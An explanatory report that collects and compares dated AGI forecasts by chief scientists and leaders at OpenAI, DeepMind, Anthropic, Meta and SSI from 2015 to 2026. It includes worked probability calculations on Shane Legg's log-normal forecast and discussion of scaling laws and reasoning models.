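# When AI labs' chief scientists have expected AGI: their dated forecasts from 2015 to 2026

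## Who made the forecasts, what they predict, and how to compare them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do practically any cognitive task a human can. Some of the leading AI companies exist to build it. DeepMind's founders set out in 2010 to develop AGI, according to TIME's 2023 profile of one of them, Shane Legg, and OpenAI describes its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. The scientists who direct research at these companies have said in interviews, talks and blog posts when they expect AGI to arrive, and Legg has done so since well before 2015. Their forecasts are worth collecting because they see new systems before the public does. But their companies raise money on the prospect of AGI, so the job a scientist held when making a forecast is relevant to judging it.

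| Forecaster | Main post | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder and chief scientist, OpenAI | Left in May 2024; co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024; its chief executive since mid-2025 |
| Jakub Pachocki | Director of research, OpenAI | Chief scientist since May 2024 |
| Shane Legg | Co-founder and chief scientist, DeepMind | Chief AGI scientist, Google DeepMind, since April 2023 |
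| Jared Kaplan | Co-founder and chief science officer, Anthropic | None |
| John Schulman | Co-founder, OpenAI | Joined Anthropic in August 2024 and Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025; chief scientist there |
| Yann LeCun | Founding director of the FAIR research lab, then chief AI scientist, Meta | Left at the end of 2025 to start AMI Labs |
| Demis Hassabis | Co-founder and chief executive, DeepMind | Chief executive, Google DeepMind, since April 2023 |

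Hassabis is a chief executive, not a chief scientist, but his forecasts belong with the others because he also leads research. In 2023, TIME described him as heading the work on Gemini, then Google's largest planned AI model.

OpenAI (2024) announced Sutskever's departure and Pachocki's promotion on 14 May 2024. Pachocki had led research there since 2017, including the development of GPT-4, and still held the post in September 2026, when Constantin wrote about him in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (2026). Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, according to *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. He became chief executive after Gross left, as he told staff and investors in a message of 3 July 2025, which SSI posted in its *Updates* (2025).

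Schulman changed employers most often. He co-founded OpenAI in December 2015 and led the team that developed ChatGPT, as Manke of UC Berkeley noted in introducing an interview with him. He left for Anthropic in August 2024, saying he wanted to focus on alignment, which means making AI systems behave as their makers intend. He left Anthropic after five months. Goldman (2025) reported his next move in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati's startup*, citing two unnamed sources. The startup is Thinking Machines Lab, and the Wikipedia article *John Schulman* lists him as its chief scientist.

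LeCun joined Meta in 2013 and told colleagues on 19 November 2025 that he would leave at the end of the year, according to Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025). The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup* reported that he had spent five years running FAIR and seven as chief AI scientist. Fortune (2025) reported that he would be executive chairman of the new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, and was already seeking money at a valuation of about $3.5 billion. AMI Labs aims to build systems that understand physics and plan actions, as an alternative to models that predict the next word. The new company gave LeCun a commercial interest in doubting that language models lead to AGI, much as the others have one in believing it, though this doesn't make either side wrong.

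### What they predict

The seven do not all forecast the same event. Besides AGI itself, these terms come up repeatedly:

- Minimal AGI is Legg's term for an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people can typically do.
- Full AGI, also Legg's term, covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as a new scientific theory or a symphony.
- Superintelligence is AI that is smarter than humans across a very wide range of tasks.
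- An automated research intern, in OpenAI's usage, carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days.
- An automated AI researcher, again OpenAI's term, can deliver larger research projects autonomously.

An automated AI researcher could arrive before AGI, since AI research does not require every human ability. It could also make AGI arrive sooner through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems.

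Dates for different events cannot go into one ranking. Legg gives minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expects full AGI three to six years after it, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. That puts full AGI around 2031 to 2034. If another scientist predicted full AGI in 2032, a list sorted by year would make Legg look four years more optimistic, even though their forecasts for full AGI agree.

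Surveys of forecasts have often treated dates for different levels of AI as equivalent. *AI timeline predictions*, a blog post on whether these forecasts have improved, reduced each forecast to a single year. It used dates for partial or superintelligent AI unchanged, on the grounds that the list held about as many systems below human level as above it. The resulting errors may roughly cancel in a large collection, but they will not among seven named people.

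### Forecasts, targets and moving dates

A forecast states when the speaker expects an event, with or without a probability, while a target is a date by which a company aims to build something. Companies may choose ambitious targets to focus their staff, and a manager can sincerely aim for a date while thinking a later one more likely. OpenAI's dates for its research intern and its automated AI researcher are targets. If the company misses one, nobody's forecast was wrong unless the speaker also said they expected to meet it.

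Many statements commit the speaker to even less. "AGI could come within five years" means only that the chance is above zero, so five years without AGI would not refute it. "A 50% chance by 2028" commits the speaker to a specific probability, though one outcome tests it only weakly, because someone who gives even odds should not be surprised either way.

Speakers often say how many years away AGI is instead of naming a year. Adding that number to the date of the statement gives an arrival window, the calendar years that the forecast implies. "Five to ten years", said in a 2023 interview, gives a window of 2028 to 2033, while the same words in 2026 give 2031 to 2036. A speaker who repeats them in 2026 has therefore moved the forecast three years later.

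A forecaster who says every year that AGI is "ten years away" is predicting 2025 in 2015 and 2035 in 2025. Forecasts by different people have long shown a similar pattern. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) collected 95 dated predictions and found that the most common answer, from experts and non-experts alike, was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. It could not distinguish the expert predictions from the non-expert ones, or from past predictions that had already failed. However, predictions by different people don't show that any one of them kept moving a date. Showing that requires comparing one person's statements over time.

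A forecaster can push back a predicted date without having made a mistake. Suppose that AGI depends on a breakthrough that has a 10% chance of happening in any given year, regardless of earlier years. The average wait is ten years, and after a year without the breakthrough it is still ten years. There is a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) that the breakthrough will not have come after a decade. But this reasoning assumes that research in the meantime has not brought the breakthrough any closer. A scientist who reports steady progress and still repeats "ten years" has to explain why the remaining work now looks longer than it did before.

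### Legg's forecast as a worked example

Legg's forecast was public by 2009, and he gave enough numbers to show how a probability forecast works. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) wrote that for ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. He added that when it happened, sceptics would deny it. Fernhout (2009) had quoted the post on a mailing list by 8 December that year.

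He expected the fastest supercomputers to reach about 10¹⁸ calculations a second by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030, so he concluded that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle. The remaining problem was the algorithms. Based on neuroscience, he believed that the brain was a fairly sensible design for an AGI, and that researchers were close to understanding its system for reinforcement learning (learning from reward). He considered the cortex harder and doubted that neuroscientists would explain it soon, but he guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce models able to fill its role.

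In the same post, Legg gave about 2025 as the single most likely year (his mode) and 2028 as his mean, the average of all possible years weighted by their probability. The mean was later because he gave some probability to the years from 2030 to 2040. He also thought there was a 90% chance that the right year fell between 2018 and 2036. By the end of 2011 he had described his forecast as a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, assuming nothing like a nuclear war happened.

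A log-normal distribution describes a quantity whose logarithm follows the familiar bell curve. It suits waiting times because it cannot go below zero and has a long tail on the late side. Two numbers fix it, μ for the centre of the bell curve and σ for its width, and they give:

- mode = exp(μ − σ²)
- median = exp(μ)
- mean = exp(μ + σ²/2)

The median is the year by which the chance reaches 50%. Other percentiles work the same way, so the 10% point is the year by which the chance reaches 10%.

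Legg did not state a starting point for the waiting time, so this calculation assumes the end of 2009. The mean is then 18 years away and the mode 15. Dividing the formula for the mean by the formula for the mode gives exp(1.5σ²), which must equal 18/15. So σ² is ln(18/15)/1.5, or about 0.12, and σ is about 0.35. The median is 16.9 years away, close to 2027. Dividing the median waiting time by exp(1.28σ) gives the 10% point, about 2021, and multiplying by the same factor gives the 90% point, about 2036.

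We can check this against Legg's own 90% range. If his range leaves out 5% of the probability at each end, the curve gives 2019 to 2040, which ends four years later than his. If he meant the shortest range that holds 90% of the probability, the curve gives 2018 to 2037, almost exactly what he wrote.

On this curve, AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by about the end of 2026. Someone who had held this forecast since 2009, and updated it only because AGI had not yet arrived, would now have a median of about 2031. Still forecasting 2028 requires another reason for optimism, such as recent progress.

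Commenters under the 2009 post questioned how narrow the range was. Carl Shulman argued that anyone 90% sure of 2018 to 2036 needed a good explanation of why other capable people disagreed, and named the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum as one who disagreed strongly. Legg answered that few people followed both theoretical neuroscience and the growth of computing, and that the few he had asked gave roughly similar estimates. He conceded that his sample was quite likely biased.

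His answers to the LessWrong website in 2011 were much less certain. He gave human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, a 50% chance by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2050, assuming no catastrophe halted progress.

| Chance that AGI has arrived | Log-normal from the blog | LessWrong, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2021 | 2018 |
| 50% | 2027 | 2028 |
| 90% | 2036 | 2050 |

The middle years nearly match, but the LessWrong answer has a much longer upper tail. The blog's curve puts the chance of AGI by 2050 above 99%, while the LessWrong answer puts it at 90%. A log-normal can also fit the LessWrong years, but only with σ about twice as large, which moves the mean to about 2033 and the mode to about 2022. Yet at the end of the same year, Legg repeated his mean of 2028 and mode of 2025. The two sets of numbers can't both be exact, most likely because he had a firm view of the middle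 of the distribution and only a rough one of its edges.

Later sources have interpreted 2028 in different ways. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* records it as Legg's expected year, which is a mean, while TIME reported it as a 50% chance, which is a median. The mean and median are a year apart on the narrow curve and about five years apart on the wide one. Legg told TIME in 2023 that he had made the prediction more than two decades earlier and had not changed his mind. But in 2009 he said his date had been 2025 for a decade, and 2028 appeared only when he worked out a distribution.

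### The proto-AGI prediction

On 31 December 2011 Legg added a prediction with a much earlier deadline. He expected to see an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning by the end of 2019. It would be a system with:

- basic vision
- basic sound processing
- basic control of movement
- basic language abilities
- the capacity to solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

The system would essentially have to learn the first four, with little programmed in advance.

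Legg's prediction did not come true on time. By the end of 2019, researchers had built separate machine-learning systems for each of these abilities, at least in rudimentary form, but no well-known system combined them. The nearest match was Gato, which DeepMind presented in 2022. It was a single neural network that could caption images, hold a conversation, play video games and stack blocks with a robot arm. It did not process sound, and how well it handled really new problems is debatable. Legg had predicted that he would see such a system, so the forecast was a miss, even though someone could arguably have built one by 2019 if a laboratory had made it a priority. He was off by a little over two years if Gato qualifies, and by longer if it does not.

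## Forecasts from 2015 to 2024

By 2015, Legg had been publishing AGI forecasts with dates and probabilities for at least six years. Hassabis, LeCun and Sutskever spoke of "decades" and gave no probabilities. Over the next nine years, Hassabis's and Sutskever's forecasts moved much closer to Legg's dates, while LeCun's hardly changed. In this table's arrival windows, "decades" means at least 20 years and "many decades" means at least 30.

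| Date | Speaker and post | Event | Timing given | Arrival window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2015 | LeCun, director of AI research, Facebook | AI like that in the film *Her* | "decades away" | 2035 or later |
| 4 Nov 2015 | Hassabis, head of DeepMind | Human-level general AI | "many decades away" | 2045 or later |
| Jan 2016 | Sutskever, research director, OpenAI | Full human-level AI | "some number of decades" | 2036 or later |
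| 5 Apr 2017 | LeCun, same post | Machines that match human intelligence | Decades, and not within five years | 2037 or later |
| 9 Nov 2018 | Sutskever, research director, OpenAI | AGI | Near-term AGI "a serious possibility" | None |
| Feb–Apr 2019 | Sutskever, chief scientist, OpenAI | Computers at least as smart as humans in every way | "tens of years, it's unknown" | None |
| 2022 | Schulman, co-founder, OpenAI | AI better than humans at most jobs | "five years or so" | About 2027 |
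| Mar 2023 | Sutskever, chief scientist, OpenAI | AGI | Declined to give a number | None |
| May 2023 | Hassabis, chief executive, Google DeepMind | Human-level AI | Could be "just a few years" away | Possible by 2033 |
| 5 Jul 2023 | Sutskever, chief scientist, OpenAI | Superintelligence | "could arrive this decade" | Possible by 2030 |
| 26 Oct 2023 | Legg, chief AGI scientist, Google DeepMind | AGI | 50% chance by 2028 | Even odds by 2028 |
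| Feb 2024 | Hassabis, chief executive, Google DeepMind | AGI-like systems | Would not be surprised within a decade | Possible by 2034 |
| Mar 2024 | LeCun, chief AI scientist, Meta | Human-level AI | At least a decade, probably much more | 2034 or later |
| 15 May 2024 | Schulman, head of post-training, OpenAI | AI that replaces him in his job | Median of "maybe five years" | 2029 |

### "Decades away", 2015 to 2017

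LeCun's first statement comes from an email interview with Business Insider, *Here's what Facebook's artificial intelligence expert thinks about the technology's future*. The interview appears to date from soon after August 2015, since it describes Facebook's assistant M, launched that month, as new. Asked about the obstacles to human-like AI, LeCun said researchers had "no idea" what they all were, which made a date very hard to predict. The main obstacle he could name was unsupervised learning, in which a machine learns by observing, as babies do, without people labelling the examples. Language models overcame that obstacle for text within about five years, since they learn by predicting the next word, which the text itself supplies. LeCun's forecast dates still changed little, for reasons he gave in 2024.

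Hassabis put human-level AI further off in a lecture at the British Museum. *Will smart machines out-create us?* (Bell, 2015) quoted him as saying that it was "many decades away" but that the debate about its ethics should start now. He gave no explicit reason for the date, but he did stress how narrow a famous system could be, saying that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, could not have played noughts and crosses. Many of his listeners worked in television, and one asked about Stephen Hawking's fears of AI, so a distant date was also reassuring. Legg, his co-founder, was then giving even odds of human-level AI by 2028, 13 years away.

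Two months later, Sutskever said on the podcast Talking Machines that full human-level AI "might perhaps be invented in some number of decades" (transcribed in Muehlhauser 2016, *Sutskever on Talking Machines*). Like Hassabis, he mentioned the timeframe while arguing that work on safety should begin anyway.

LeCun was firmer in April 2017, when he said in a New York speech that machines that could match human intelligence were still decades away (Castellanos, 2017, *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*). In a longer excerpt on OODA Loop, he dismissed the idea that "some secretive company" would find a solution in five years, saying "It's not happening." This five-year forecast came true, as no company had built AGI by April 2022.

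### Sutskever in 2018 and 2019

On 9 November 2018 Sutskever told the AI Frontiers Conference that OpenAI had reviewed six years of progress and concluded that "near term AGI should be taken as a serious possibility". His main reason was that deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, had repeatedly broken through barriers that people thought insurmountable. Synced's *OpenAI Founder* listed his evidence:

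- The error rate on ImageNet, a test of image classification, fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.1% in 2016.
- Scores for English-to-French translation on the BLEU scale, which compares a machine's output with human translations, rose from 37 in 2014 to 45 in 2018.
- Neural networks could generate convincing images.
- Systems trained by reinforcement learning beat professional players at games such as Go.
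- The computing power used to train the largest networks had grown more than 300,000-fold in six years, which works out at a doubling about every four months.

Each of these results concerned a narrow task. The case for AGI was that one family of methods had produced them all and kept improving with more computing power. Synced contrasted this with the view of Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, who argued that deep learning was one tool among many and unlikely to produce AGI alone.

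Sutskever sounded more cautious when Reese interviewed him for Gigaom's podcast *Voices in AI Episode 85* (2019), saying AGI would take "some number of years, something [like] tens of years, it's unknown". He mentioned that OpenAI had recently released GPT-2, which it announced on 14 February 2019, and the episode appeared on 18 April. The interview therefore took place three to five months after the conference talk in which he called near-term AGI a serious possibility.

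He could honestly have made both statements without changing his mind, for example if he gave AGI a 15% chance of arriving within ten years and his median estimate was 30 years away. His purpose also differed. At the conference he was urging researchers to prepare for risks, which even a modest probability would justify. With Reese he was describing OpenAI's long-term purpose, and he said he could not predict when it would be achieved because nobody knew what problems lay ahead. He expected deep learning to remain in use until general intelligence arrived, but said that "important missing pieces exist".

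### What the scaling laws changed

In these years, Kaplan co-wrote a paper that made progress look more predictable. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), he and nine colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained language models of many sizes and measured their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Loss fell along a smooth curve, a power law, as they increased the model's size, its training data or the computing power, as long as the other two were not limiting performance. For computing power C, loss was proportional to C^−0.05, so ten times the computing power cut it by about 11%, and halving it would take about a million times as much. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and details such as the network's shape mattered little. Researchers who had thought that progress depended on unpredictable ideas now had reason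 to expect a good part of it to come from spending more money, and some moved their forecasts earlier. However, the paper did not establish how low the loss had to be for a model to do what people do, or whether any loss would be low enough.

OpenAI tested the trend the same year with GPT-3, a model about a hundred times larger than GPT-2. Schulman later said that GPT-2 had not fully convinced him and that he changed his own and his team's research only after GPT-3. In 2022 he said on the podcast TalkRL that he expected AI, in "five years or so", to do better than humans at most of the jobs they did at the time. That implies a date of about 2027 for a standard that is demanding but lower than AGI.

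### Four statements from 2023

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever how long it would be until AGI. Sutskever replied, "I hesitate to give you a number", and added that optimists who work on a technology tend to underestimate how long it will take. He compared language models to a Tesla, which can seem to do everything a driver does but still be far from reliable. He thought models might be at the same stage, with work still needed to make them robust and well behaved.

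The history of self-driving cars suggests how long that work can take. Google was testing cars on public roads by 2010, and its sister company Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020. Ten years from 2023 would be 2033, but Sutskever did not draw a date from the analogy. He predicted only a "good multi-year" period in which AI would be very valuable but not yet AGI. He also thought it quite likely that AGI would not take exactly the same form as the models of the time. He had a better idea of the remaining problems than he had in 2019, which could shorten a forecast without making it precise.

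Hassabis was less guarded in May, when he told a Wall Street Journal event that human-level AI could be "just a few years" away and might come within a decade, as Bove (2023) reported in *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*. He saw no reason for progress to slow down. His 2015 forecast of "many decades" had implied 2045 at the earliest. He now thought 2033 or sooner was possible, at least 12 years earlier, although he was describing a possibility rather than making a prediction as he had in 2015.

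On 5 July, Sutskever and Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, wrote in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that superintelligence "seems far off now" but "could arrive this decade", a bolder claim than Sutskever had made in March. A superintelligent system could also do what an AGI does, so the claim implies some chance of AGI by 2030 as well, though they did not say how large. In a footnote, they stressed their uncertainty about the speed of progress and explained that they had chosen to focus on superintelligence because it was harder to align than AGI.

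The post announced a new team and invited engineers to apply, so OpenAI had a reason to make the problem sound urgent. The team's goal was to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, using 20% of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both its leaders had left.

In October, on Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast, Legg again gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028. He was using AGI to mean roughly what he calls minimal AGI. EDRM's *Shane Legg's Vision* (2023) dates the interview to 26 October. Legg expected someone to tell him in 2029 that he had been wrong, and said he would not be surprised if AGI had not arrived by then.

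His reasoning went back to about 2001, when he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. If computing power and data both grew exponentially, algorithms that could exploit this growth would become more valuable, so more people would look for them. Better algorithms would make computing power and data more valuable, which would attract further investment. He had expected that in the 2020s developers could train models on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and he thought this had happened. The remaining problems seemed to him solvable "with a number of years of research".

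### LeCun's case against language models

Hassabis kept to his new range in 2024. He told Patel in February that he wouldn't be surprised to see AGI-like systems within the next decade. He also said that DeepMind had begun in 2010 as a 20-year project and was on track. That would mean finishing in 2030, which is hard to reconcile with the "many decades" he had told his audience at the British Museum. The 20 years may have been a target and the lecture his forecast, or he may have been more cautious in public than among colleagues.

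LeCun disagreed with all of this and explained why in a March 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He argued that an intelligent system has to understand the physical world, remember things persistently, reason and plan, and that language models could do none of these, or only in a very primitive way. He expected systems with all four abilities to take at least a decade and probably much more, because researchers had to solve each problem, combine the solutions and deal with unforeseen difficulties. That gives 2034 or later, close to what "decades" had implied in 2015 and 2017.

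His calculation about data ran directly against Legg's. A large language model learned from about 10¹³ tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 million bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

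So the child has taken in more than 50 times as much data as the model. LeCun concluded that people learn most of what they know by observing and interacting with the world, and that text carries too little information to replace that experience. Legg's claim is true if we count words, and LeCun's if we count bytes reaching the eye.

Fridman objected that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may hold far more knowledge than a byte of vision. LeCun answered that language only approximates the mental models people use, for example when they imagine a bottle turning, and that those models have little to do with words. But his own research gives Fridman's objection some support. LeCun said that systems trained to predict every detail of a video had failed, because nobody can predict the texture of a carpet before the camera reaches it. His alternative, the joint-embedding predictive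 architecture (JEPA), works with abstract descriptions instead. One part of the network produces descriptions of a complete image and a damaged copy of it, and another part is trained to predict the first description from the second, which lets the network ignore unpredictable detail. If most visual detail is worth ignoring, a raw byte count exaggerates how much the child learns from seeing. People born blind also develop normal intelligence without any visual data.

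Sutskever had defended language models more directly a year earlier, though not in reply to LeCun. He told Patel that to predict the next token really well, a model has to understand the reality that produced the text, including the thoughts and feelings of the people who wrote it. LeCun thought a system could probably build a model of the world through prediction, but most probably not by predicting words. They disagreed about whether text contains enough information to reconstruct the world that produced it, which can be settled only by building the systems.

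LeCun also argued that a language model produces one word after another without planning its answer, like a distracted person replying automatically. Sutskever had already suggested a remedy in 2023, when he said that models were poor at reasoning in several steps if they had to answer at once, but quite good if they could "think out loud". In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to do this, and by July 2025 language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. These results are strong evidence against the claim that language models can't really reason. The claim about the physical world does not depend on that one, and LeCun has kept to his conclusion. Brown University (2026) reported that in April 2026 he described the industry's bet that language models would reach human-level intelligence as "complete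 BS".

In 2023, Legg named episodic memory (memory of particular events) and slow, deliberate reasoning as the areas where language models needed to improve. His list overlapped with LeCun's, but Legg expected to add such abilities to existing models within years, whereas LeCun thought they required a different kind of system.

### Schulman's two numbers

Patel's interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, which Metacast's listing (2024) dates to 15 May 2024, is subtitled "Reasoning, RLHF, & plan for 2027 AGI". RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The transcript does not support the subtitle's suggestion that Schulman predicted AGI in 2027 or that OpenAI had planned for it.

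Patel asked what OpenAI would do if AGI arrived the following year. Schulman answered that he didn't think it would, but that the conversation was still useful, and "It could be two or three years instead." He was making the hypothetical less far-fetched. His only forecast in the exchange was that AGI would not arrive in 2025, which proved correct. He had just described the scenario as AGI coming "way sooner than expected", so his own central estimate must have been later.

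At the end of the interview, Patel asked him for his median date for AI replacing him in his job, and he said "Maybe five years", meaning 2029. His job was to lead post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant, so the forecast is closer to an automated AI researcher than to AGI. It is two years later than the 2027 implied by his 2022 remark about most jobs. That doesn't necessarily mean he had pushed his forecast back, since a leading researcher's job may well be harder to automate than most.

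Schulman expected the next gains to come from training models on long tasks, because most training data until then had covered single steps. He also expected better models to recover from their own mistakes with less data. He thought weaknesses would remain, such as poor taste in research or trouble with ambiguous instructions. He did not expect training on longer tasks alone to produce AGI. He suggested that within one or two years a model might carry out a whole coding project from high-level instructions, writing the files and testing them. Anthropic and OpenAI had both released coding agents that worked this way by May 2025.

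### How other researchers answered

Legg's 2028 and Schulman's 2029 were early by the standards of their field. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Legg's bar was lower, since minimal AGI need not beat every expert on cost, but that probably does not explain the whole 19-year gap between 2028 and 2047.

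When the survey asked instead about machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply, the 50% date moved to 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation too. A preference for humans in some jobs can hardly explain the later date, because the question told the researchers to ignore such advantages and consider only what was feasible. The 69-year gap between answers to such similar questions suggests that many of the researchers did not have a settled forecast.

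The forecasts had also moved quickly. A similar survey a year earlier had given AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2060. The new date was 13 years earlier, and ChatGPT had been released between the two surveys. Even the new forecasts may have been too late. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the researchers had not expected AI to manage simple Python programming until 2025, though it could probably do so already.

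## Forecasts made in 2025

Hassabis shortened his forecast at the start of 2025. In October 2024 he had told The Times Tech Summit that AGI was still a decade away, according to Varanasi's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis explains what needs to happen to move*. A widely repeated version has him saying "as soon as 10 years", which would make 2034 the earliest date, not the expected one. In an interview published on 23 January 2025, he said "we're probably three to five years away" (Kantrowitz, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, 2025). By March he was back to five to ten years, and he kept that forecast until December.

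| Date (2025) | Speaker and post | Event | Timing given | Arrival window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan | LeCun, chief AI scientist, Meta | New designs replace today's language models | Three to five years | 2028 to 2030 |
| 23 Jan | Hassabis, chief executive, Google DeepMind | AGI | "Probably three to five years" | 2028 to 2030 |
| Mar | Hassabis, same post | First forms of AGI | Five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
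| 1 Apr | Kaplan, chief science officer, Anthropic | Human-level AI | Two to three years | 2027 to 2028 |
| May | Pachocki, chief scientist, OpenAI | Original research by AI | By the end of the decade | By 2030 |
| Jun | Hassabis, same post | AGI | "Maybe 50%" in five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
| 28 Oct | OpenAI (target) | Automated research intern | September 2026 | Not a forecast |
| 28 Oct | OpenAI (target) | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Not a forecast |
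| 28 Oct | Pachocki, same post | Superintelligence | Possible in under a decade | Possible by 2035 |
| Nov | LeCun, same post | A new approach to AI | Perhaps five to ten years, human-level AI later | 2030 to 2035 for the approach |
| 25 Nov | Sutskever, chief executive, SSI | AI that learns as well as a human | "5 to 20" years | Late 2030 to late 2045 |
| 2 Dec | Kaplan, same post | Decision on letting AI train itself | Between 2027 and 2030 | 2027 to 2030 |
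| 4 Dec | Hassabis, same post | AGI | "5 to 10 years" | Late 2030 to late 2035 |
| Dec | Legg, chief AGI scientist, Google DeepMind | Minimal AGI | 50% chance by 2028 | Even odds by 2028 |
| Dec | Legg, same post | Full AGI | Three to six years after minimal AGI | About 2031 to 2034 |
| Dec | Schulman, chief scientist, Thinking Machines Lab | AGI | Declined to predict | None |

### What reasoning models changed

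Between Hassabis's October and January statements, OpenAI announced o3, the successor to its reasoning model o1. Developers train such models by giving them problems with checkable answers, letting them write out their reasoning, and reinforcing the reasoning that leads to correct answers. Scores rose quickly on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that people with PhDs in the field can mostly answer and other people can't, even with a search engine. GPT-4 had done only slightly better than guessing, o1 scored about 70%, roughly level with the PhDs, and o3 beat them. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek reproduced many of o1's results with a simple version of the method. Its reinforcement learning probably cost only about $1 million, so the largest companies could spend a thousand times as much.

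This mattered for forecasts because developers were starting to run short of new text to train on, and they could keep a reasoning model's correct solutions and train the next model on them. Kaplan described a second scaling trend, in reinforcement learning, in a talk on 16 June, *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI* (2025). About four years earlier, Andy Jones, working alone with perhaps a single graphics chip, had trained programs to play the board game Hex and found that their skill rose in a straight line as he increased the computing power. Kaplan thought researchers had been slow to notice that reinforcement learning scaled like this.

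Reasoning models probably explain some of the new optimism that winter, but Hassabis did not credit them. He still listed reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory among the abilities that models lacked. His standard for AGI was also high. Kantrowitz quoted him asking whether a system could invent Go, not just play it well, or arrive at relativity with only the information Einstein had.

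That standard may help explain why the shorter forecast did not last. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind CEO Demis Hassabis predicts first AGI systems within decade* reported that he had returned to five to ten years, and in June he told Wired that the chance of AGI in that time was "maybe 50%". His median was therefore somewhere between 2030 and 2035. In December, according to Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025), he said on stage that scaling up language models was the minimum, and that he suspected AGI would also need "one or two more big breakthroughs" as important as AlphaGo or the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Waiting for breakthroughs could justify repeating five to ten years, but it does not explain the January forecast, which was either a brief change of mind or a loose answer to an interviewer who had just suggested "a couple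 years".

### Kaplan and the length of tasks

Kaplan's forecast was the first of the year. In a podcast published on 1 April, he explained why human-level AI was "now likely to arrive in 2-3 years instead of by 2030", in the wording of Exponential View's *Are we ready for human-level AI by 2030?* (2025). A week later he gave a talk titled *Human Level AI by 2030* (2025) at the Perimeter Institute, a physics institute in Canada. He had already used that title, with a question mark, for slides that were online by mid-2024. The talk's title is consistent with the podcast forecast, because arrival in 2027 or 2028 would also be arrival by 2030.

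In the slides for *Human Level AI by 2030?*, Kaplan set a lower bar than Hassabis, using "human-level" to mean roughly AI that can do knowledge work. He did not claim that robotics was easy, and thought nursing might be among the last jobs that machines take over. He accepted that AI systems learn less efficiently than people, by a factor of perhaps a thousand or more, but considered this irrelevant because he thought only capability matters for AI's effect on the world. Sutskever took the opposite view in November.

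In June, Kaplan cited as evidence the work of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to do it, and reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time. It had found that this length doubled about every seven months. Kaplan said that if the trend continued, models would move from tasks that take minutes or hours to tasks that take days, weeks and eventually years.

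The date depends heavily on the doubling time. In early 2025 the best models could manage software tasks of about an hour. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, a little over seven doublings away. At seven months per doubling, models would reach it in mid-2029, too late for Kaplan's window. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* puts the doubling time since 2024 at four months, which would bring the date forward to autumn 2027, early enough for Kaplan's forecast. But the tasks are mostly in software and have clear measures of success, and a model that fails half the time needs somebody to check its work. Kaplan called the measure very imprecise.

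He thought the remaining work was "relatively simple". Models needed the knowledge of an organization that someone gains by working there for years, and the ability to track their progress on long tasks and to handle images and eventually robots. They also needed training signals for work with no single right answer, such as telling a good joke or showing good taste in research. This last requirement is the hardest to call simple, since the success of reasoning models depended on answers that a computer could check.

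### Pachocki's forecasts and OpenAI's targets

Pachocki made his first widely reported forecast as chief scientist in an interview with the journal Nature in May. According to *OpenAI's Chief Scientist*, a summary on AiNews.com, he expected AI to produce original research by the end of the decade and to have a measurable effect on the economy. 21CTO's *Can AI Soon Write Its Own Software?* reported that he also expected AI to write useful software almost on its own in 2025. The software forecast held up fairly well, since by the end of 2025 many programmers were handing whole tasks to coding agents, though they still had to review the results.

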